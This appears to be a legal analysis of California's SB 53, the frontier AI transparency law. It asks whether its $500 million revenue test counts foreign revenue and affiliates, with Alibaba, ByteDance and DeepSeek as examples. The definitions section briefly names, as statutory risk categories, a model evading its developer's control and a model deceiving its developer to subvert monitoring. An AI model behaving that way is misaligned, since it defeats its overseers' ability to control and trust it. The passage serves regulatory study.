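# Whether global revenue brings foreign AI developers under California SB 53's duties for large frontier developers

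## What does SB 53 require, and which developers does it cover?

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called by its bill number, SB 53, is a California law about the most heavily trained AI models and the companies that build them. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following a year later, according to the National Law Review. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *California's SB 53*, describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

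SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and it does not create a licence or ban any model. Developers must explain publicly how they handle the most severe risks and report serious incidents to the state. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", a category defined by the amount of computation used to train a model and the previous year's revenue of the company and its affiliates. A foreign company can meet both thresholds, but whether it then owes duties to California is a harder question, which has to start from the law's definitions.

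### The definitions

The definitions are in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial archive copy of the enacted text, includes them in full. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations".

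An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Integer operations use whole numbers, and floating-point operations use numbers with a fractional part. The threshold, 10^26, is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second, roughly the pace of a high-end AI processor, would need more than 3,000 years to reach it. Ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days of continuous running. The threshold is a total number of operations, although legislative staff once described it as operations per second. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

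A **frontier developer** is "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The definition covers a person who intends to use that much computing power as well as one who already has, so a company can qualify months before it has a product, or without ever having one. The definition does not require the person to live, incorporate or keep an office in any particular place.

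A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, "together with its affiliates", had "annual gross revenues" of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An **affiliate** is anyone who controls the developer, anyone the developer controls, or anyone "under common control" with it, whether directly or through other companies. A parent company, a subsidiary and a sister company under the same parent can therefore all be affiliates. The section does not define "annual gross revenues" or "control".

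To **deploy** a frontier model is to give "a third party" access to it, whether to use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. Selling access through an app and posting the model for anyone to download both count. Giving outsiders the model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count.

### Two tiers of duties

Much of the statute depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion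 or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The statute requires both this scale of harm and one of these kinds of conduct, although the Future of Privacy Forum lists them as alternatives.

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm. Those three are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, loss of control of a model that results in death or bodily injury, and tampering with or theft of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) with the same result. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

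The table lists the main duties. Provisions numbered 22757 are in the Business and Professions Code. Section 1107.1 is in the Labor Code and protects employees responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

| Who owes it | Duty | What triggers it | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Publish a transparency report: website, contact mechanism, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | 22757.12(c)(1) |
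| Every frontier developer | Report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovering the incident, or discovering the imminent risk | 22757.13(c) |
| Every frontier developer | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Making a statement | 22757.12(e)(1)(A) |
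| Every frontier developer | Not silence or retaliate against covered employees who report dangers or violations; give them notice of their rights | Status as a frontier developer with such employees | 1107.1(a), (d) |
| Large frontier developers only | Write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework; review it at least yearly | Status as a large frontier developer | 22757.12(a), (b)(1) |
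| Large frontier developers only | Publish a changed framework, with reasons, within 30 days | Making a material modification to the framework | 22757.12(b)(2) |
| Large frontier developers only | Add summaries of risk assessments, their results, outside evaluators' involvement and other steps under the framework to the transparency report | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | 22757.12(c)(2) |
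| Large frontier developers only | Send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Status, on a schedule: every three months, or another reasonable interval the developer specifies | 22757.12(d) |
| Large frontier developers only | Make no materially false or misleading statement about following the framework | Making a statement | 22757.12(e)(1)(B) |
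| Large frontier developers only | Run an anonymous internal reporting process for covered employees | Status as a large frontier developer | 1107.1(e) |

The law's central requirement is a frontier AI framework, a document in which the company describes how it approaches ten matters, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the mitigations it applies, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. The company chooses its own thresholds and mitigations, but it must comply with its framework, so commitments that used to be voluntary become legally binding once it publishes them.

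The framework requirement is also an *entity-level duty*, meaning one that applies to a company because of what it is, not because of a particular sale, release or event. A company that has trained a frontier model, took in $600 million last year, and uses the model only inside its own offices owes no transparency report, because it has deployed nothing. It must still write, publish and follow a framework. This matters a good deal for foreign developers, because one can ask whether a release reached users in California, but having a certain amount of revenue isn't tied to any particular place.

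SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to include summaries of catastrophic risk assessments in their transparency reports. A smaller frontier developer can satisfy the reporting requirement with what is basically a product description. Secondary accounts sometimes miss this difference, as when the Future of Privacy Forum describes the summaries as part of every frontier developer's report.

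### Only large frontier developers face the civil penalty

The revenue test has a second job, which is easier to miss. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces the penalty clause, and its subject is "A large frontier developer". Such a developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it

- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the chapter requires;
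- makes a false or misleading statement of the kinds the chapter forbids;
- fails to report a critical safety incident; or
- fails to comply with its own framework.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty.

The penalty clause in section 22757.15 does not cover smaller frontier developers, even though they must also publish transparency reports and report incidents. A frontier developer with $499 million in revenue that never publishes a transparency report has broken the law, but the Attorney General cannot seek a penalty under that section. The Legislative Counsel's summary, which appears with the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), omits this limit and refers only to a civil penalty for noncompliance. The employee protections are enforced differently. A covered employee can sue any frontier developer under the Labor Code and may win an injunction and attorney's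 fees.

For a foreign company over the compute threshold, the $500 million revenue test determines both whether it owes the extra duties and whether it faces this penalty for breaching any of them. A single maximum penalty would be only 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

### How the threshold reached $500 million

The revenue test was a late addition. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, regardless of the developer's revenue. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and policy experts, and SB 53 was meant to implement the group's June 2025 report.

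The 8 July 2025 version of the bill determined which developers it covered by compute alone. Senator Scott Wiener still promised the next day, in the press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that the bill would apply only to a few well-resourced companies. The reasoning seems to have been that only developers with a great deal of money could reach the 10^26 threshold. That version included a finding that the threshold captured only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars on their models.

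A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, set out an amendment that added a second condition, annual gross revenues above $100 million. Staff explained that the working group had found compute an imperfect measure, best suited to a first screening, and that the committee wanted to spare smaller startups. The $100 million figure came from a transparency proposal that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had published earlier that month. The amendment applied this threshold to the revenue of "the person" who trained the model and did not mention affiliates.

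Amendments of 5 September raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and split the duties into two tiers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), dated 11 September, lists the increase among several concessions to opponents, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of independent audits. It supports the tiers on the grounds that better-resourced developers should carry stricter obligations while every frontier developer keeps a baseline. The higher threshold takes an independent developer earning $300 million out of the upper tier, but the amendments also count affiliates' revenue, so a lab with almost no sales of its own can now be included if its parent earns enough.

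The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued that the bill should apply according to a model's risk rather than its developer's size, because small developers can build powerful systems. They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example and quoted the working group, which had cautioned against generic developer-level thresholds for the same reason. The trade groups somewhat overstated the gap, since a frontier developer below $500 million still has the baseline duties, but they had a point about penalties. Their DeepSeek example concerned whether a small company might escape the law, which is a separate issue from whether a Chinese company could be subject to it.

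The definitions may change again. Section 22757.14 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update them. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* in California Agency Reports, a state register. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered. Verification may be difficult when the developer is a private foreign company that doesn't publish its accounts. The department sends its recommendations to the Legislature, which alone can change the definitions.

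### None of the definitions names California

Under SB 53, where a model was trained does not affect whether it is a frontier model. Deployment requires a third party, but that party need not be Californian. The law sets a $500 million revenue threshold for large frontier developers and does not specify where the revenue must come from.

According to the Legislative Counsel's summary of SB 53, an existing California law on training data requires developers to post documentation for generative AI systems "made publicly available to Californians for use". SB 53's definitions contain no comparable limit. The omission could be read as a choice to cover developers everywhere, and the act's instruction to construe it liberally gives some support to that reading.

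Other details suggest that the drafters were thinking mainly about American companies. A developer may redact its published documents where US national security or "any federal or state law" requires it. SB 53 has no matching allowance for foreign law, so a company whose own government forbids a disclosure would have to justify the redaction on another ground, such as trade secrets. However, the September analysis listed DeepSeek's R1 among its examples of modern frontier models, so committee staff knew that some leading developers were foreign. They were using "frontier model" loosely, to mean the most advanced systems, so the remark is weak evidence of what the Legislature intended.

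If revenue earned outside California counts, a company that trained its model in Beijing, sells it only in Asia and took in $600 million last year would therefore fit the wording of "large frontier developer".

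## Does the $500 million test count revenue earned outside California?

The $500 million test very probably counts revenue earned outside California. The definition of a large frontier developer has no geographic limit, and the state's Attorney General refused to limit the same phrase in California's privacy law to California revenue. The narrower reading is arguable, but it requires a limit that the Legislature did not write, and that limit would exempt many of the well-funded companies that lawmakers seem to have had in mind.

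Counting foreign revenue only measures a company's size. Whether SB 53 imposes duties on a company of that size depends on the territorial reach of each duty, which needs a separate argument.

### What the words mean

The enacted text, as reproduced by GovBuddy, applies the test to the "annual gross revenues" of a developer and its affiliates "collectively". In ordinary speech and in accounting, a company's annual revenue is what it took in from its sales over the year. Someone who asked a company for that figure and received only its sales in one state would think the answer wrong or at least evasive.

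The other words in the definition also suggest that revenue earned outside California counts. "Gross" normally means before subtracting anything. "Collectively" calls for a sum across a group of companies, and the definition of an affiliate does not require any of them to be in California or the United States. Limiting the test to California revenue would require adding "from California" after "revenues", and nothing in the definition favours that addition over "from the United States".

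The law's stated aims also favour counting total revenue. Section 22757.14, on the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations, describes the intended targets as "well-resourced frontier developers", and the Legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A dollar earned in Tokyo pays for as much safety testing as one earned in Los Angeles. Total revenue is also simpler to apply and easier for outsiders to verify, both of which the department must consider. Listed companies publish their total revenue, and hardly any publish a figure for California. The department's instructions concern future amendments, so they are only indirect evidence about the present wording, but they show what the Legislature thought the category was for.

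The narrow reading, which counts only California revenue, would also make the threshold much higher in practice. California produces about 14% of American economic output, so a company whose US sales followed the same pattern would need roughly $3.6 billion in US revenue to earn $500 million in the state. The September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as covering developers with "over $500 million in annual revenues" and listed the increase from $100 million as a concession to opponents. If the threshold had really been several billion dollars in US revenue, the analysis would surely have mentioned this much larger concession.

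### The same phrase in California's privacy law

The best evidence from outside SB 53 comes from the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which gives residents rights over the personal data companies hold about them. According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, the act covers a for-profit company that does business in California, handles residents' personal information and meets at least one of several size tests. One test is annual gross revenue above $26.625 million, up from $25 million before January 2025.

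When the Attorney General was writing regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), commenters asked in ten written comments whether the act's $25 million threshold meant revenue from California consumers or worldwide revenue. According to the California Attorney General's *FSOR Appendix A*, which summarizes the comments and responses, the office answered that the act does not limit the threshold to revenue generated in California or from California residents, and that a regulation adding such a limit would be "inconsistent with the CCPA". The office did not use the word "worldwide", but Mondaq's *Clarifying the $25 Million Threshold in the Final CCPA Regulations* (2020) took the answer to mean total global revenue. That is a fair inference, since the commenters had offered only those two options and the office rejected one.

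This is probably the closest thing SB 53 has to a precedent. Both laws use the phrase "annual gross revenues", and both now measure it over the preceding calendar year. The Attorney General's office gave the answer and is the only office that can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, so it would probably take the same view of a foreign developer's revenue under SB 53.

Still, a court could disagree with the response to comments, which is neither a regulation nor a judgment. It is also unclear whether SB 53's drafters had the CCPA in mind, because committee staff traced the revenue test to Anthropic's transparency proposal.

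A more important difference is that the CCPA separately requires a connection to California, and SB 53 does not. According to another response in the same document, an out-of-state company selling to Californians falls under the CCPA because it "does business in the State of California", wherever it is based. The CCPA can therefore count worldwide revenue without covering every company that earns enough. The Attorney General's answer is good evidence about how to add up a developer's revenue, but it does little to show that every developer with enough revenue owes duties to California.

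### How other statutes write the test

Some laws are more explicit about counting worldwide revenue. California's 2010 supply-chain disclosure law, *SB 657*, requires retailers and manufacturers to disclose what they do about slavery and human trafficking among their suppliers. As enacted, it applies to those doing business in the state with "annual worldwide gross receipts" of more than $100 million. The current version, as published by FindLaw, takes its definitions of "gross receipts" and "doing business" from the state tax code. Florida's Digital Bill of Rights, a privacy law for very large technology companies, also uses the word "global" in its revenue test.

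California's climate disclosure laws are less explicit. SB 253 requires companies to report greenhouse gas emissions if they do business in California and have "total annual revenues" above $1 billion. A companion law, SB 261, requires reports on climate-related financial risk and has a $500 million threshold. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) had to define revenue for both laws, and it adopted the definition of "gross receipts" in section 25120(f)(2) of the tax code. According to Goodwin's *California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), CARB's final rule returned to a definition that the board had first proposed at its opening workshop.

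Practitioners, though, seem to have readily accepted that revenue earned outside California counts towards the SB 253 threshold. Greenberg Traurig's *CARB Adopts Initial Climate Disclosure Reporting Regulations* (2026) describes that threshold as $1 billion in "total global annual revenue", although the phrase "total annual revenues" does not include the word "global". The rule addresses a company's connection to California separately. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *CARB Adopts Regulations to Implement SB 261 and SB 253*, a company does business in California if it seeks profit there and is organised or commercially based in the state, or if its sales there exceed the lower of 25% of its total sales and an amount set by the tax authority ($735,019 in 2024).

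| Law | Revenue wording | Separate California condition | How officials or lawyers read the revenue test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "annual gross revenues", with affiliates, above $500 million | None in the definition | Nelson Mullins, a law firm, advises testing consolidated group revenue |
| Privacy law (CCPA) | "annual gross revenues" above $25 million, now $26.625 million | Doing business in California | California Attorney General: not limited to California revenue |
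| Supply-chain law (SB 657) | "annual worldwide gross receipts" above $100 million | Doing business in California | Worldwide, by its own terms |
| Climate law (SB 253) | "total annual revenues" above $1 billion | Doing business in California | Greenberg Traurig: total global revenue |

The advice in the table's first row comes from Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*, a compliance guide that tells companies to check whether their "consolidated gross revenue (including affiliates)" passed $500 million. The guide mentions no California limit, but it doesn't discuss whether one applies. It also isn't wholly reliable, because it says SB 53 has no explicit annual review of the framework, while section 22757.12(b)(1) requires one. The guide shows little more than how one firm reads the phrase on its face.

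### The case for counting only California revenue

SB 53's revenue test contains neither "worldwide" nor "in California". A developer trying to stay out of the upper tier could argue that omitting "worldwide" limits the test to California revenue, because the Legislature used that word in the supply-chain law. Courts sometimes draw such inferences. But the Legislature also knows how to write "in California", and the revenue tests in the privacy and climate laws have not been limited to California revenue even though those laws also omit "worldwide".

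A tax case helps explain why SB 657 might include the word "worldwide." California taxes a share of a multistate company's income, calculated partly by comparing the company's sales in the state with its sales everywhere. In a dispute involving Microsoft, the California Supreme Court explained that "gross receipts" measure both. The term doesn't specify a location, so other words in the formula identify the California portion. A drafter who borrowed the term from a statute that divides receipts by state had good reason to add "worldwide" for clarity. SB 53 borrows nothing from the tax code, so its drafters had less reason to add the word.

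The developer could add that SB 53 carries penalties, and that courts resolve doubts about penal laws in favour of the person facing punishment, so any ambiguity in "annual gross revenues" should benefit the company. But courts generally apply that rule only after the text and purpose have failed to settle the meaning, and here they mostly do settle it. The penalty is also civil, and the act's instruction to construe it liberally weighs against the developer's reading.

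The territorial objection is harder to dismiss. It does seem odd for a California disclosure law to apply to a company with no sales, staff or users in the state, and counting worldwide revenue makes it easier for such a company to qualify as large. But reading "revenues" more narrowly would not resolve the objection, because frontier developers below $500 million still have the baseline duties, which have no revenue test. A court worried about foreign companies with no link to California would have the same worry about those duties, so it would do better to ask what connection to the state each duty requires.

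Suppose a developer based in Seoul has trained a frontier model and has $700 million in worldwide revenue, including $20 million from customers in California. If all its revenue counts, the company exceeds the $500 million threshold and would be a large frontier developer. If only California revenue counts, it falls below the threshold and would be a frontier developer but not a large one.

The developer's $20 million in California sales is more than 25 times the amount that counts as doing business in the state under the climate rule. The climate laws cover only entities formed under American law, so a Korean parent would be exempt whatever its revenue. The privacy law's revenue test would also treat the developer as a $700 million company. It is hard to see why the Legislature would have wanted an AI safety law to treat it as a $20 million company, and nobody appears to have argued for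 that while the bill was pending.

### When a company becomes large

The definition uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so revenue can change a company's tier only on 1 January. Suppose a frontier developer's annual revenue first passes $500 million in October 2027. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, because until then the preceding calendar year is 2026. It remains one throughout 2028, even if its sales fall sharply in February.

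SB 53 gives a newly large company no grace period. The company must have a published framework from January 1, before its accountants have closed the books for December. A developer that is on track in the autumn to pass $500 million in sales for the year therefore has to prepare a framework before it knows for certain that it needs one.

CARB chose a gentler test for the climate laws, which uses the lower of a company's revenues in its two previous fiscal years. According to FBT Gibbons' *CARB Opens Rulemaking on SB 253 and SB 261*, the board wanted to stop companies from moving in and out of coverage because of a one-time transaction, a restructuring or a single unusual year. SB 53 has no similar provision. The next table applies both methods, each with a $500 million threshold, to an imaginary developer whose fiscal year is the calendar year and whose revenue before 2026 was lower still.

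| Year | Revenue in that year | Large under SB 53 during that year? | Over the line on CARB's two-year method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $380 million | No | No |
| 2027 | $620 million | No: 2026 revenue was $380 million | No |
| 2028 | $560 million | Yes: 2027 revenue was $620 million | No: the lower figure is $380 million |
| 2029 | $450 million | Yes: 2028 revenue was $560 million | Yes: the lower figure is $560 million |
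| 2030 | Any amount | No: 2029 revenue was $450 million | No: the lower figure is $450 million |

A single large licensing deal could thus put a developer in the upper tier for only one year. SB 53 also does not adjust its threshold for inflation, whereas the privacy law's figure has already risen once. A company whose sales only keep pace with inflation will therefore move closer to $500 million.

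### What counts as revenue

Even if revenue counts wherever a company earns it, SB 53 has no accounting rules for calculating the total. An agency could not easily supply them, because the September amendments removed a provision in an earlier version of the bill that would have let the Attorney General redefine the covered developers by regulation. Unless the Legislature acts, a court hearing a penalty case would have to answer these accounting questions.

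The older privacy law doesn't help much. Kagan (2020) reported in *CCPA and Franchises* that the Attorney General, when asked how a franchisor should calculate its revenue for that law's $25 million test, said only that the question needed further analysis. The tax definition that CARB adopted is more detailed, but SB 53 does not refer to it. CARB also tied its test to the gross receipts that companies report to California's tax authority, and a foreign developer that files no California return reports no such figure.

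Suppose customers pay $600 million for a chatbot through app stores, and the stores keep 30%, leaving the developer $420 million. Accounting standards allow either figure to be the developer's revenue, depending on whether the developer or the store counts as the seller. The word "gross" supports counting $600 million, but if the store is the seller, the $180 million it keeps was arguably never the developer's revenue.

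Money that investors pay for shares is not revenue under any ordinary definition, so a laboratory that has raised $10 billion and sells almost nothing stays below the $500 million threshold. But if it keeps that $10 billion in the bank at 4%, it earns $400 million a year in interest. Companies outside finance usually report interest separately from revenue, which is a reason not to count it, though a regulator could point out that the statute has no exception for it.

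Asset sales raise a similar problem. Mondaq's *CARB Issues Proposed Regulations Implementing SB 253 and SB 261* notes that the tax definition counts the full price of property sold, without subtracting what the seller paid for it. A developer with $450 million in ordinary sales that also sold old computer chips for $80 million could have $530 million in gross receipts for tax purposes. Its accounts would normally show $450 million in revenue and list a small gain or loss on the chips separately. The accounting figure seems to fit the word "revenues" better, but relying on it would be risky.

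SB 53 sets the threshold in dollars but does not specify an exchange rate, and the choice of rate can decide whether a company with revenue near $500 million exceeds it. Revenue of 3.6 billion yuan is about $507 million at 7.1 yuan to the dollar and about $493 million at 7.3. Accountants normally convert a year's revenue at the average rate for that year. That method is sensible here too, because the company earned the money throughout the year.

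SB 53 uses calendar-year revenue, whereas CARB's climate rule uses fiscal years. Many companies close their books at the end of March or June, so they need to work out a separate figure for SB 53. For example, a developer with a March year-end might report $380 million for the year to March 2027 but earn $510 million in calendar year 2027 ($110 million, $120 million, $130 million and $150 million by quarter). It would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, even though none of the annual accounts it had published by then showed revenue above $500 million.

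The definition does not restrict revenue to AI or any other line of business. A carmaker that trains a frontier model counts its car sales, and an online retailer that trains one counts its grocery sales. In its caution about company-wide thresholds, which the trade groups quoted, the working group noted that they might catch "massive, established companies in other industries" that were only exploring AI, because they do not separate the AI business from the rest. Lawmakers had this warning and kept a company-wide test anyway. That makes it very difficult to argue that only AI revenue counts, and it fits the aim of reaching developers with ample resources, whatever the source of the money.

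Suppose a developer earns $300 million from outside customers, and its subsidiary earns $250 million by selling computing services only to the developer. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $550 million. Consolidated accounts, which treat the group as one business and cancel its internal sales, give $300 million. "Collectively" could describe either total, but the consolidated figure makes more sense, because putting its computers in a separate company should not push a group over the threshold. Nelson Mullins also refers to consolidated revenue. This method is harder to apply when the affiliates have a common owner but no consolidated accounts, since someone then has to find and cancel the internal sales.

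## Whose revenue is added to the developer's own?

SB 53 adds together the revenue of the developer, anyone who controls it, anyone it controls, and anyone under the same controller. All of an affiliate's revenue counts, even if the common owner holds only part of its shares. The total can therefore depend heavily on the meaning of "control", which the act does not define. It probably means practical power over a company's decisions, which a shareholder can have with less than half of the votes.

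Under any sensible definition of an affiliate, a laboratory inside a large technology group has the group's revenue added to its own. The definition matters more for start-ups with one big outside investor, and for DeepSeek, whose founder also co-founded a hedge fund. Even with enough revenue, each of these companies would fall under the act's heavier duties only if it also had a model above the compute threshold and the duties applied to it abroad.

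### Adding up the group

The calculation starts with the person that trained the model and follows the chain of control up to whoever has no further controller. The group consists of that final controller and everything it controls, directly or through any number of other companies. The total is the sum of their revenues, excluding sales between members of the group.

Take an imaginary laboratory in Oslo. A holding company owns 80% of it, and a shipping magnate owns the whole holding company.

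| Company | Connection | Revenue last year | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Trained the model | $5 million | Yes |
| Data-labelling firm | The laboratory owns all of it | $30 million | Yes |
| Holding company | Owns 80% of the laboratory | None | Yes, but adds nothing |
| Shipping line | The magnate owns all of it | $480 million | Yes |
| Hotel chain | The magnate owns 20% of it | $900 million | Only if 20% gives her control |

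The laboratory is over the line at $515 million even without the hotels, and almost all of that comes from ships.

The act defines a large frontier developer as one that "together with its affiliates" had the required revenue in the preceding calendar year, but it does not specify when to determine who the affiliates are. On the simplest reading, the relevant revenue is what the developer and its current affiliates earned last year. If a large company buys a frontier developer in June, the developer then becomes a large frontier developer on the day the sale closes, although a change in revenue alone can change its status only on 1 January. A court could instead count only companies that were affiliates during the preceding year, which would give the developer until January to write its framework. The first reading better fits the aim of finding well-resourced developers, but the wording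 allows both.

### What "control" probably means

A US Securities and Exchange Commission rule, reproduced by the legal research site Casemine, defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, directly or indirectly. That power can come from voting shares, a contract or any other source, and the rule sets no minimum shareholding.

California's general corporate law uses nearly the same words, but requires more than 50% of the voting power only for three named sections, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code*. Under the state's privacy law, in a copy published by the compliance vendor Prighter, a majority of votes is enough, but so is a "controlling influence" over management. The state's banking law is broader still, since 25% of the votes is always enough and the law presumes control at 10%, according to Public.Law's *Financial Code section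 1250*.

| Law | Test of control | Can a holder of 40% of the votes have control? |
|---|---|---|
| US securities rules | Power to direct management and policies | Yes, depending on the facts |
| California corporate law, general rule | Power to direct management and policies | Yes, depending on the facts |
| California corporate law, sections 181, 1001 and 1200 | More than 50% of voting power | No |
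| California privacy law | More than 50% of any class of voting shares, control over the election of most directors, or a controlling influence over management | Yes, depending on the facts |
| California banking law | 25% of any class of voting shares, or power to direct management and policies | Yes, automatically |

A court would most likely give "control" in SB 53 its general corporate meaning. The act defines an affiliate in standard wording, and Justia's *CA Corp Code § 150* (2015) has a close version of it in California's corporate law, where the practical test of control applies. The blog post *40% Is Less Than A Majority But Can It Be "Control"?* (2014) likewise describes the test in one of that law's merger provisions as factual control. The Legislature uses explicit language when it wants to require a majority of votes.

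The definition of an affiliate closest to SB 53's is in the banking law. Public.Law's *Financial Code section 1470* has almost identical wording but uses the banking test of control. The Attorney General could argue from this that a 10% shareholder presumably controls an AI developer. That argument seems weak, because the banking definition applies only to its own chapter and SB 53 does not refer to it.

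*How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (Laster, 2026) traces the practical test to a 1912 case in which the US Supreme Court found that the Union Pacific railroad controlled another company with 37.5% of its stock, later 46%. Congress expressly declined to tie control to 51% of the votes when it passed the Securities Act in 1933. Of the 30 states that define control in their securities rules, 25 use the federal definition, and none sets a percentage below which control is impossible.

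Laster is a Delaware judge taking one side in an ongoing dispute. In 2025 Delaware's legislature adopted a stricter definition of a controlling stockholder, which requires at least a third of the voting power. He also chose laws that use control to hold powerful shareholders accountable, whereas SB 53 uses it to measure the size of a group. His survey is still good evidence of what American legislatures usually mean by "control".

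A majority test would be easier to apply, because both the laboratory and outsiders could count votes. Laster quotes the securities lawyer A. A. Sommer, who wrote in 1966 that years of rulings on control had produced "no mathematical standard, no slide rule computation". Two law firm guides to SB 53, Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) and one by Nelson Mullins, tell developers to count affiliates' revenue but do not explain what control means.

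The two tests give different answers in several common arrangements. An investor with 40% of the votes can often choose the board if hundreds of small shareholders hold the rest, so it may have practical control without a majority. An investor with 60% passes a majority test but may not run the company if it has agreed to let the founders appoint most directors.

The question is harder for joint ventures. If two large technology companies each own half of a laboratory, neither owns more than 50%, so a strict majority test would leave out the revenue of both. A practical test would depend on who makes the decisions, but a parent that can only block decisions does not obviously direct the laboratory. SB 53 has no equivalent of the special rule in California's privacy law for joint ventures in which each member has at least a 40% interest.

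A start-up that gets nearly all its computing power from one cloud company may have to do what that company wants, regardless of who owns the start-up's shares. The federal definition includes control by contract and makes no exception for suppliers, but the banking law excludes commercial contracts for goods or non-management services. A court would be wise to apply the same exception to SB 53, because otherwise a developer's main chip supplier might count as its affiliate.

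### The duties stay with the developer

Under the privacy law, a company that controls a covered business, shares its branding and receives its customers' data becomes a covered business too. SB 53 has no equivalent rule. Affiliates' revenue can make a developer count as large, but only the developer is subject to the duties and the penalty. In the Oslo example, the laboratory must write a framework, but the shipping line has no obligations under SB 53.

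Deployment requires "a third party", but the act does not say whether an affiliate counts as one. A laboratory could give its model to a sister company that sells access to the public, then argue that it had not deployed the model and that the sister company had not trained it. The text could be clearer, but that argument should fail because the laboratory is using its own group to reach outside customers.

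It can also be unclear which company in a group is the developer. In large groups, a subsidiary often trains the model while the parent pays for it. The subsidiary has plainly "trained" the model, but the parent might be a developer too, because the definition also covers a person who "initiated the training".

Those words most naturally mean starting a training run that has not yet finished. The clause beside them, about computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", likewise covers both finished and unfinished training. On that reading, a parent does not become a developer just by paying for a subsidiary's work, and a bank that lends money for chips is certainly not one. But if the parent's executives order the run, its engineers set it up and it takes place in the parent's data centre, it would be artificial to say that only the subsidiary initiated it. Both companies could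 then be developers of the same model.

Whether the parent or the subsidiary trained the model matters less for the revenue test, because their revenues are added together either way. It still matters for enforcement, because the Attorney General would rather sue a parent with assets than a subsidiary with none, and the affiliate rule does not make the parent liable for the subsidiary's penalty.

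### Alibaba and ByteDance

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group that develops the Qwen models, reported revenue of about 996 billion yuan ($137 billion) for the year to March 2025, more than 270 times SB 53's threshold. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is private, but press reports estimated its 2024 revenue at well above $100 billion. Both groups are clearly above the threshold, even without later figures or an exact conversion to calendar years.

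If the AI team is a division of the main company, the group's sales are the developer's own revenue. If the team is in a separate subsidiary, the affiliate rule adds the revenue of the rest of the group.

The corporate structure of these groups does show why a majority test would be a poor choice. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of some internet businesses, so Alibaba and other groups with offshore parent companies control certain Chinese companies through contracts and own none of their shares. Under a test based only on votes, such a company could count as independent, and if it trained a model, its parent's billions in revenue would be excluded. The practical test includes that revenue because it covers control by contract.

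### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

For DeepSeek, the answer depends on its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Fortune (2026) describes the company as owned by Zhejiang High-Flyer Asset Management, a hedge fund manager, but registry filings suggest that the owner is Liang himself. Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported from the filings that his direct stake had risen from 1% to 34%. *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, from the newsletter CIW, dates the change to April 2026 and says that a partnership Liang controlled held the other 66%.

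Liang has kept that control despite taking outside investment. DeepSeek raised more than $7.4 billion in June 2026, and most outside investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. The investors got no votes, except for a state investment fund that bought its stake directly, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, citing The Information. A later round cut Liang's stake from 81.65% to 67.4%, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026).

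Liang therefore controls DeepSeek under either test. The newer shareholders include Tencent and China Mobile, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator*. But all the shareholders other than Liang together own less than a third of the company, so their revenue should not count toward DeepSeek's.

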